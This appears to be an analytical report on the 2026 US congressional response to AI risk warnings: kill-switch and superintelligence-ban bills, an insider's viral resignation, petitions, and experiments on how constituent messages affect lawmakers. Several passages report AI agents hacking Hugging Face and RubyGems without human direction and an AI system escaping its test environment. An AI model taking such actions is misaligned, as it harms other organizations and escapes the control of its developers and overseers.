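Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to slow down or shut off a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The government would use milder measures for less severe incidents. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the technical records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* includes the size of the fines.

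California's SB 1047 had included a similar shutdown requirement, which Scott Wiener left out of the law that passed a year later. The federal version attracted a mixed group of supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought preemption, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that companies able to shut down their AI agents would win customers from those that could not.

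A shutdown switch works only on computers the developer controls, and only after someone notices the problem. OpenAI did not know for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu believes the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, whose copies a company can't recall once people have downloaded them.

The Sanders bill goes much further, and its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second test covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

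The word "match" makes the ban broader than its name suggests. The best models of 2026 already perform as well as skilled people on many tasks, so a regulator could conclude that the ban covers products on sale now. A petition for the bill, Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, admits that the definition is contested. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that many laws use categories that experts have to interpret, and that proof of superintelligence might arrive too late to act on. That is a reasonable argument for giving a regulator some discretion, but it is less persuasive when a wrong guess could send a developer to prison for 20 years.

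The pause would last until the new agency was running and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models, which could take years. Even an administration that disliked regulation would have to staff the agency before American companies could resume their work. The ban itself would be permanent, whereas the 2025 statement had left open the possibility of lifting it.

### September 8 to September 16

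Coxon had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He gave up his equity when he left. On September 8 he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030 (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

Former insiders had issued similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at above 10%. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the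 source of the figure of 100 million views, argues that Congress took notice because Hubinger confirmed the warning so quickly. That is plausible, since lawmakers could not dismiss a current research leader as a disgruntled former employee.

The reaction in Washington began the next day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. By September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had asked for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, circulated a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House immediately and keep it in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*).

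The companies' leaders joined in on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk said they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. When the House returned on September 14, it had four working days left before members went home to campaign.

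In a letter dated September 15, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to have the House take up bills on AI oversight, security and transparency immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the signers included Lieu and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with the preemption clause. Although they wrote at the height of the alarm, the signers based their argument on AI incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed. They asked for particular attention to critical infrastructure and the financial system.

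Johnson canceled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early.

Coxon's post clearly turned extinction from a subject that a few members raised into one that dozens felt they had to comment on within three days. But both bills predated the post, and their sponsors mostly used the attention to promote what they had already proposed. The post also followed weeks of news about AI systems hacking other companies. That same week, on September 11, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before attacking Hugging Face. Nobody can separate the post's effect from that of these stories.

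### How many people asked Congress to act

Campaigners gave the public several ways to take part. 5 Calls included both bills in its script on federal AI regulation, alongside requests about data centers and the administration's dealings with China. It also had a separate page for the Kill Switch Act. Its AI regulation page does not show how many calls were made.

Resistbot lets people sign an open letter by texting a code to a phone number, then delivers the letter to their members of Congress. A user named Michael created the petition for the Sanders bill on September 10. It had 1,893 signers by September 25, and nearly half of them (881) had signed in the previous seven days, after the House had gone home.

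A second petition, Resistbot's *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It’s Too Late*, dates from October 9 and had 2,756 signers by October 27. It asks for independent safety tests, legal liability for developers, whistleblower protection, and a ban on letting AI improve itself without approval until outside experts have verified safety standards. The account Don't Destroy NASA Science created it, so some signers may have joined that account for a different cause. Resistbot also sells promotion by text message, reaching an estimated 160 people for $10, so a petition's growth can depend partly on what its supporters spend.

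The petition for the Sanders bill collected about one signature for every 53,000 reported views of Coxon's post. Its signers would average four or five for each of the 435 House districts. The 2025 petition against the federal freeze on state AI laws gathered more than 60,000 signatures without a similar burst of publicity.

These figures cover only part of the campaign. Other groups can collect signatures on their own sites or on Action Network, which hosts petitions and letter-writing pages mainly for progressive organizations, and many people call or write without using any tool. View counts also overstate the number of people reached, since the same user can see a post several times, and many viewers lived outside the United States. Still, the comparison shows that a huge audience is a poor guide to how many constituents a lawmaker will hear from.

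The timing also suggests that the calls did not start the reaction in Congress. Luna asked for a special session the day before the Resistbot petition appeared. The lawmakers Solender quotes on September 11 talked about the researchers and about their own bills, and none mentioned calls or mail from constituents. Supporters of AI safety rules had about a week to turn a surge of attention into pressure, while SOPA's opponents had 17 months to prepare.

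### Why the House went home

Harry Reid only had to postpone a vote to satisfy SOPA's opponents, but Johnson would have had to choose among competing bills, find time for one and get it through his chamber in four days. An election was seven weeks away.

Johnson opposed an emergency session on AI. He told CNN on September 13 that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in one, "we will lose the race to China," and proposed that members sit down with the heads of the AI companies. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported the next morning that a group of House Democrats wanted him to delay the recess, but they were in the minority and could not control the schedule. McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026) noted that by September 18 the House had left and would not return until after the midterms.

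Republicans also held the Senate, where the response was slower but less dismissive. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Senators were working on a bipartisan bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them. The News International wrote on September 12 that Ted Cruz was cosponsoring such a bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, but eNCA reported three days later that no text had appeared.

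President Trump's position changed several times. On September 14 he called the fears about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), he said in early November "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders on November 19 that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation."

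Trump's softer remarks in the fall suggest that the subject had become harder for him to dismiss. They did not commit him to any bill, and by late November he was again speaking against strong rules.

Before their party won both chambers in November, many Democrats had described AI as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said it should be a top priority for the next Congress. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had not decided whether to create the select committee, though Solender's sources thought it had a decent chance of being created. Some members worried that the new committee would take power from their own.

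Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the Sanders bill had become law by early December. The current Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to start again with new bills. Democratic leaders can then give those bills a hearing, which the Republican leaders did not do in September. A bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and would have to survive a possible veto.

### Doubts in both parties

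Several Republicans thought the AI companies were asking for rules that would help the companies themselves. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the warnings "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to shut out new competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, companies had often asked him for regulation because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. All three spoke to Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

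Some on the left were also suspicious. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that a mass panic is the worst time to make policy and that officials should use the laws they have. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic were quickly spending their investors' money, so a slowdown might suit them financially. Amodei's essay suggested letting the largest companies coordinate their approach, which Wimbish and Dayen argue would amount to a cartel.

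These arguments fit the chief executives better than they fit Coxon, who gave up his equity and accused his former employers of recklessness. They also apply more to a licensing system with high fixed costs, which could protect large companies from small ones, than to a law that would halt the large companies' most important work and threaten to dissolve them. It would be strange for those companies to seek such a law, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed the Sanders bill. An agreement among companies to slow down would raise a competition problem, which is one reason to prefer that Congress set the pace in public.

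Using existing laws is a sensible first step, since breaking into another company's computers is already illegal. But prosecutors usually have to show what a person intended, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face without human direction. Existing laws also mostly apply after harm has happened.

Other lawmakers doubted the prediction. "I think he's wrong," one senior House Democrat said of Coxon, speaking anonymously to Solender. The lawmaker added that people who made such extreme forecasts usually damaged their own credibility, but still supported a select committee because it would learn about AI so that other members' staff wouldn't have to. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, took a middle position. He wanted AI to flourish and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking."

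Sponsors of narrower bills could work with members who held any of these views. A lawmaker who dismisses warnings of extinction may still want a company to be able to switch off a program that is attacking a bank, but has little reason to support a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, had tested in March 2026 which AI harms make people want to act. The group described a "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, because most people tell pollsters they want stronger regulation but few act on it. It planned to randomly assign people to eight conditions, show them different harms, and measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

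The trial had 3,467 British participants, more than twice as many as the lab had budgeted for. If it kept all eight conditions, there were about 430 people in each. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports these scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental damage, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships, and 14 for human extinction, the lowest of all the harms tested.

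The index appears to rank harms relative to the top one, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show how many more people signed after reading about the environment than after reading about extinction, which would matter most to a campaign.

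Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People also responded more to harm that was already happening and to harm that threatened others they cared about. The lab assigned the topics at random but could not assign anger, so people already inclined to protest may have been angrier.

An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential change, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. The two studies differ on which harm works best, perhaps because they offered different choices, but extinction came last in both.

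A post about extinction could still reach 100 million views partly because people can read a post without acting on it, and the visible petitions were small. The trial also tested harms as topics, whereas Coxon was an insider who had given up money to speak and who named the companies he blamed, which gave readers someone to be angry with. And the trial's participants in March had not yet heard of an AI system escaping its test environment and hacking a company. After July the danger was easier to picture, even for people who doubted that it would end in extinction.

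The September alarm therefore doesn't refute the trial, which didn't show that warnings about extinction always fail. Repeating the trial after September would be the best way to find out whether public attitudes had shifted.

Warnings about extinction also seem to work better in private meetings with politicians than in appeals to the public. ControlAI, with a staff of three in Britain, persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. In meetings, its staff could answer each politician's questions and ask for one specific commitment.

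Campaigners may be able to raise present and future harms together. In an experiment with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people worry more about catastrophe but not less about immediate harms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to record their reactions as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with jobs, data centers, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face hack, and ended with catastrophe.

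The 5 Calls page follows a similar order, starting with electricity costs before bioweapons and the threat to humanity. But focus groups are small, and participants who turn a dial to show approval won't necessarily call Congress.

### Data centers and local vetoes

Opponents of data centers have taken the clearest public action against the AI industry. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were organizing against these projects in 2026, a number that more than doubled in the first three months of the year. They complain about electricity bills, water, noise and damage to the landscape. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

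*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's march of 300 people with a small-town Pennsylvania petition that collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended a data center project. It treats the gap as proof that people respond to harm close to home. But some of the gap exists simply because signing a petition takes a minute, while joining a march can take a day. Where the signatures come from also matters more than their number, because in a small town, 1,800 people may be a large share of the voters who elect the officials considering the project.

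A town council or zoning board can also stop a project by refusing one permit, and opponents know when it meets. PauseAI has no comparable meeting to attend, because stopping superintelligence would require national governments to pass laws and then agree with one another.

Local opposition in Tucson, Arizona, changed a planned data center complex but did not stop it. In August 2025, after residents had packed public meetings about water and electricity, the city council unanimously refused to annex the site of the large complex, known as Project Blue. Without annexation, the developer could not rely on city water. It then changed the design to use much less water for cooling and kept pursuing the same site under county rules.

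The same thing could happen to a national campaign that relied on this anger to win AI safety rules. A company can answer complaints about noise and electricity by moving a building, installing quieter fans or paying for its own power, all without changing the models that run inside. Many people who oppose a local data center may have no view on how developers should test AI for dangerous abilities.

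Sanders has tried to join the two causes. Earlier in 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, and they cited the 2023 pause letter in support. A moratorium would limit the computing power available for training, so it bears more directly on safety than a fight over one site. But local opponents who mainly want protection from higher utility bills could settle for much less than a moratorium.

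In September, Johnson refused to rush a safety bill. The same week, he scheduled a House vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the effect of data centers on electricity costs. According to 5 Calls, the bill is only a request that state regulators consider making data centers pay their own grid costs.

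## What controlled studies show about messages to lawmakers

The effect of most online campaigns, like that of Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026, is hard to separate from the effect of other events. Public pressure tends to arrive when a bill is already in trouble, partly because organizers choose fights they think they can win.

Famous campaigns are also a biased sample, because people remember them for what happened afterward. Suppose 1,000 groups each run a campaign, the messages have no effect, and lawmakers were already going to do what 50 of the groups wanted. Those 50 campaigns would still look like victories, and their organizers would write about them, while most of the other 950 would leave little record. Case histories can show how pressure reached a decision, but not how much difference a typical campaign makes.

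The University of Basel blackout study avoided part of this problem by comparing lawmakers' statements just before and just after the blackout, but it covered only one blackout. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which legislators receive messages. Those who receive messages and those who don't then have, on average, the same mix of parties, districts and opinions, so any difference in their votes comes from either the messages or chance.

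### Two experiments on votes

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, published the first of these experiments in 2009. He worked with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups. The coalition's software then directed supporters' emails to only one group.

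Bergan (2023) recalls in *Contacting your legislator?* that the emails raised support on the critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. The targeted legislators received only about three each.

In 2011 Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole tested the effect of constituents' phone calls on Michigan legislators, using a bill that required schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They assigned each of the state's 148 legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed to their legislator's office.

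Bergan (2015) reports that legislators in the groups assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not produce a larger effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most subjects that a few calls are enough. The effect did not detectably differ by party or district competitiveness, though the sample of 148 legislators was too small to reveal moderate differences.

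Both effects were statistically significant, but the samples were small. If Bergan split the 120 New Hampshire legislators evenly and about half would have voted yes anyway, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. For Michigan, an even split and 80% support would give a margin of about 13 points and a range of roughly zero to 25. Adjusting for party and past votes can narrow these ranges, while a smaller control group widens them. Significant results from small experiments also tend to overstate the effect, because only a large estimate can reach statistical significance.

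How widely these findings apply depends as much on the bills studied as on the sample sizes. Bergan warns that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and he expects smaller effects on publicized, polarizing bills. Michigan's legislature passed the bullying bill by wide margins, so the calls did not determine the outcome.

The legislatures were also much smaller than Congress. A New Hampshire representative has about 3,400 constituents, so three emails are equivalent to nearly 700 from a US House district. Abernathy found that House offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so they would hardly notice 22 phone calls.

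### What later experiments found

No later experiment has clearly reproduced these results on a major bill. The closest is Yan (2020), as summarized in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023). A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

In a Canadian experiment, constituents emailed 335 MPs to ask them to post a message about climate change and public health on Twitter. Only one MP posted the suggested text. Wynes, Kotcher and Donner (2021), in *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?*, also coded 18,776 of the MPs' tweets. MPs who received more emails posted somewhat more in favor of climate action, but the relationship was only marginally significant. The 2020 conference abstract for the same study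 had reported no overall increase, with some evidence of an effect among MPs from the governing Liberal Party. Because the result changed this much between versions, the study is weak evidence that mass email works.

Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with lobbyists instead of ordinary constituents. In the first, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate briefed legislators in person on bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor those bills. In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support, also with no detectable effect.

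| Experiment | Legislators | Contact | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | 120 | Constituents' emails | Votes | +20 points |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | 148 | Constituents' calls | Final vote | +11 to 12 points |
| Wynes and colleagues, Canada | 335 | Constituents' emails | Tweets | Marginal |
| Camp and colleagues, first | 81 | Advocate's briefings | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points (standard error 2.1) |
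| Camp and colleagues, second | 210 | Lobbyist's emails | Tweets | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| Camp and colleagues, third | 206 | Lobbyist's emails and letters | Tweets | −0.9 points (1.7) |
| Camp and colleagues, fourth | 196 | Association president's email | Tweets | 0 |

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. With an estimate of −1.2 and a standard error of 2.1, a benefit of more than about 3 points is unlikely, so the veteran's briefings almost certainly did less to increase cosponsorship than the Michigan calls did to increase votes. But a legislator may ignore a request to tweet and still vote for the bill.

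Camp and colleagues conclude that the veteran's information did work when a legislative staffer delivered it, but their evidence is thin. The raw gap was 10 points, but the staffer happened to be assigned more of the popular bills. After adjusting for this, they estimate an effect of 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

They also give a general reason to doubt very large effects. Party leaders, donors, reporters, lobbyists and constituents all try to influence the same vote. These groups can't all have large, consistent and independent effects, so legislators must be ignoring most appeals most of the time.

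### Getting supporters to write

A campaign has to persuade its own supporters to act before it can persuade a legislator. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, tested how well email did this. It randomly assigned 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed a referendum, sending four-fifths of them one of four emails and the rest nothing. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) found that 3.4% of those who got an email used the campaign's tool to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of the others.

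The emails produced an estimated 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, or about 10 each. Telling supporters that the matter was urgent, or that their MP disagreed with them, made no difference on average, but past donors wrote more often when they learned that their MP disagreed. The experiment did not measure whether any MP changed position.

Personalizing a request can get more people to act. The political scientist Hahrie Han worked with a health care group that asked its 3,750 members to sign a pledge. Magee reports that 3.7% signed after a standard email, and 11% after one that quoted what members had told the group in an earlier survey.

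Alarming people can make them less likely to act. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline added a paragraph to an environmental group's emails, warning that climate change threatened either the reader's health or food supply. According to Magee, the warnings made people more concerned but reduced petition signing by 13% and 15%. In the British trial of AI-risk messages, those about extinction, the gravest harm tested, likewise had the least effect.

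### Template or personal

Most staff say a personal message matters more than a template. Public Citizen's *Personalized emails are key to boosting grassroots influence* cites a survey in which 88% of congressional staff said personalized emails influenced the lawmaker they worked for, though only about a fifth said the emails had a lot of influence. The Congressional Management Foundation says mass form emails can support a decision a member has already made, or raise an issue the office would have overlooked, but seldom change a member's mind. When the foundation showed one association's director the evidence, the director replied, "Yeah … but my boss likes to see numbers."

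These answers deserve some skepticism, since staff have good reason to tell a pollster that their boss listens to constituents. But the preference has a plausible explanation. The political scientist John Cluverius argues in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that a large volume of mail used to show that people cared because it took effort to produce. Now 10,000 emails take about as much effort to generate as 100, so the count is much weaker evidence that people care.

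Template emails still have uses. Canadian political staff told Wynes that they report tallies of constituent contact to party headquarters, and that these tallies count a copied email the same as a handwritten letter. Wynes suggests in The Conversation that copied emails are probably good enough while a party is drafting its platform, but that a message to a cabinet member needs to be more striking.

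Officials' own opinions also affect how they judge the person writing to them. Bergan, Hillary Shulman and Dustin Carnahan showed elected local officials a hypothetical email for or against raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought the person understood the issue less well, was less sincere, was less representative of the community and was more likely to have sent a form letter. Officials thought the writer understood the issue better when the email summarized and cited a study. The experiment measured opinions of the writer, so it doesn't show that citing research changes how officials vote.

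Legislators may respond more to evidence about their whole district than to mail. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed New Mexico residents about a spending proposal and gave the district results to a random half of the state's House members. Those members were much more likely than the other half to vote the way their constituents wanted. A poll includes people who would never write, and its results can move a legislator in either direction, so a campaign should commission one only if it is fairly sure what it will show.

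Congressional offices give donors more access than they give constituents. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, randomly describing the people who would attend as local constituents or local donors. Attendees described as donors were three to four times as likely to meet a senior policymaker, Magee reports.

### Comments and petitions

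The evidence on mass comment campaigns aimed at regulators is weaker, because researchers haven't studied them in randomized experiments. Steven Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns in 22 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency was less likely to cite campaign comments than other comments when it explained its decisions, and less likely to make the changes that campaigns requested.

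Of the 691 campaigns in Balla's research, environmental groups ran 411 and industry ran 198, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. The average comment was 223 words long.

Mass campaigns tend to ask for more than other commenters do, so the EPA's response doesn't prove that campaigns are useless. A trade association may want one definition fixed, while a mass campaign wants the whole rule strengthened or dropped. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, but significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy.

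In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord tries to make a fairer comparison by identifying the coalitions that lobbied on a rule and coding whether each one got what it wanted. *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking* describes the hand-coded sample as 100 rules with a mass comment campaign and 100 without. Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the comments, because the groups that organize them usually lobby Congress and seek press coverage at the same time. Judge-Lord is more confident that such campaigns as a whole affect members of Congress, who can then pressure the agency.

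Official petition sites record failed petitions as well as successful ones, so their data can correct the impression left by famous cases. Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions to the UK government in *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017). More than 99% failed to reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and only 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. Of 1,800 petitions on the White House's site, 0.7% reached its threshold. Whether a petition would succeed was nearly decided within a day or two.

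Reaching the signature threshold rarely settles the policy. The largest petition on the UK Parliament's site, a petition to cancel Brexit, got six million signatures. MPs debated it, and the government refused. An American petition to let people unlock their phones and change carriers gathered about 114,000 signatures in early 2013. The White House agreed with it, and Congress passed a law the next year, but the request was narrow and had support in both parties.

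### Letters written by AI

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would answer letters written by a machine. They asked students to write letters from the left and the right on six issues, then used these to train GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, to write more. They sent about 7,200 state legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and others by GPT-3.

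Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* found that legislators answered AI-written letters only about two percentage points less often than human-written ones. The gap was about four points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights, with no significant difference on guns, health or education. Some letters had obvious signs of AI authorship, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father.

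A reply shows that an office thought the letter worth answering, but not that the letter changed a vote. The experiment also used an early language model, and readers had little reason to suspect that a model had written the letters. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so a repeat would probably find an even smaller gap if readers were still as trusting. But congressional and state offices now know that anyone can generate a personal-sounding letter, and they may discount all such letters.

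Newer research has mostly examined the large volume of AI-assisted requests to public services, rather than how legislators vote after receiving AI-written mail. Kreps and Kriner suggested using software to detect AI text and said it could be close to 90% accurate. If such software flagged 10% of genuine messages, an office that received 1,000 genuine emails a week would wrongly suspect 100 constituents.

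### A bill seven votes short

Suppose a bill needs 56 votes in a state house with 110 members, the size of Michigan's. Without any calls, 49 members would vote yes and 61 would vote no, leaving the bill seven votes short. A campaign then arranges 22 calls to each of the 61 opponents, or 1,342 calls in all. If each opponent becomes 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the campaign gains about 7.3 votes (61 × 0.12).

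That is just enough on average, but the result would vary. If the members decide independently, the campaign has only about a 60% chance of gaining at least seven votes. The estimate also depends heavily on how many members are open to persuasion and how strong the effect is:

| Assumption | Members who might switch | Effect | Expected votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every opponent responds like the average Michigan legislator | 61 | 12 points | 7.3 |
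| The effect is at the top of the rough range | 61 | 25 points | 15.3 |
| Only 15 opponents are persuadable | 15 | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Only 15 are persuadable, and the issue is well known | 15 | 6 points | 0.9 |
| The other side's calls cancel the effect | 61 | 0 | 0 |

The first assumption is the least realistic for a prominent bill. The Michigan estimate is an average over all legislators on a subject where few had firm positions. On a bill that divides the parties, most of the 61 opponents would have made up their minds, and the campaign would need to persuade nearly half of the remaining 15.

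The People's Vote campaign shows that the simple calculation can be badly wrong. The campaign also estimated that it needed only seven more MPs, and its experiment sent about 10 extra emails to each of 346 MPs who had not supported a referendum. A 12-point effect would have won over about 41 of them, but Parliament never approved a second referendum. MPs had spent three years taking sides on Brexit, and most already knew that many of their constituents disagreed with them.

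Emails are more likely to change the outcome when a small body faces an unfamiliar question. Southern California's air board decided the gas appliance rules by a vote of 7–5, so two members switching sides would have reversed the decision. Among 12 voters, a 12-percentage-point effect would change an average of 1.4 votes, and the 20-point effect from New Hampshire would change 2.4.
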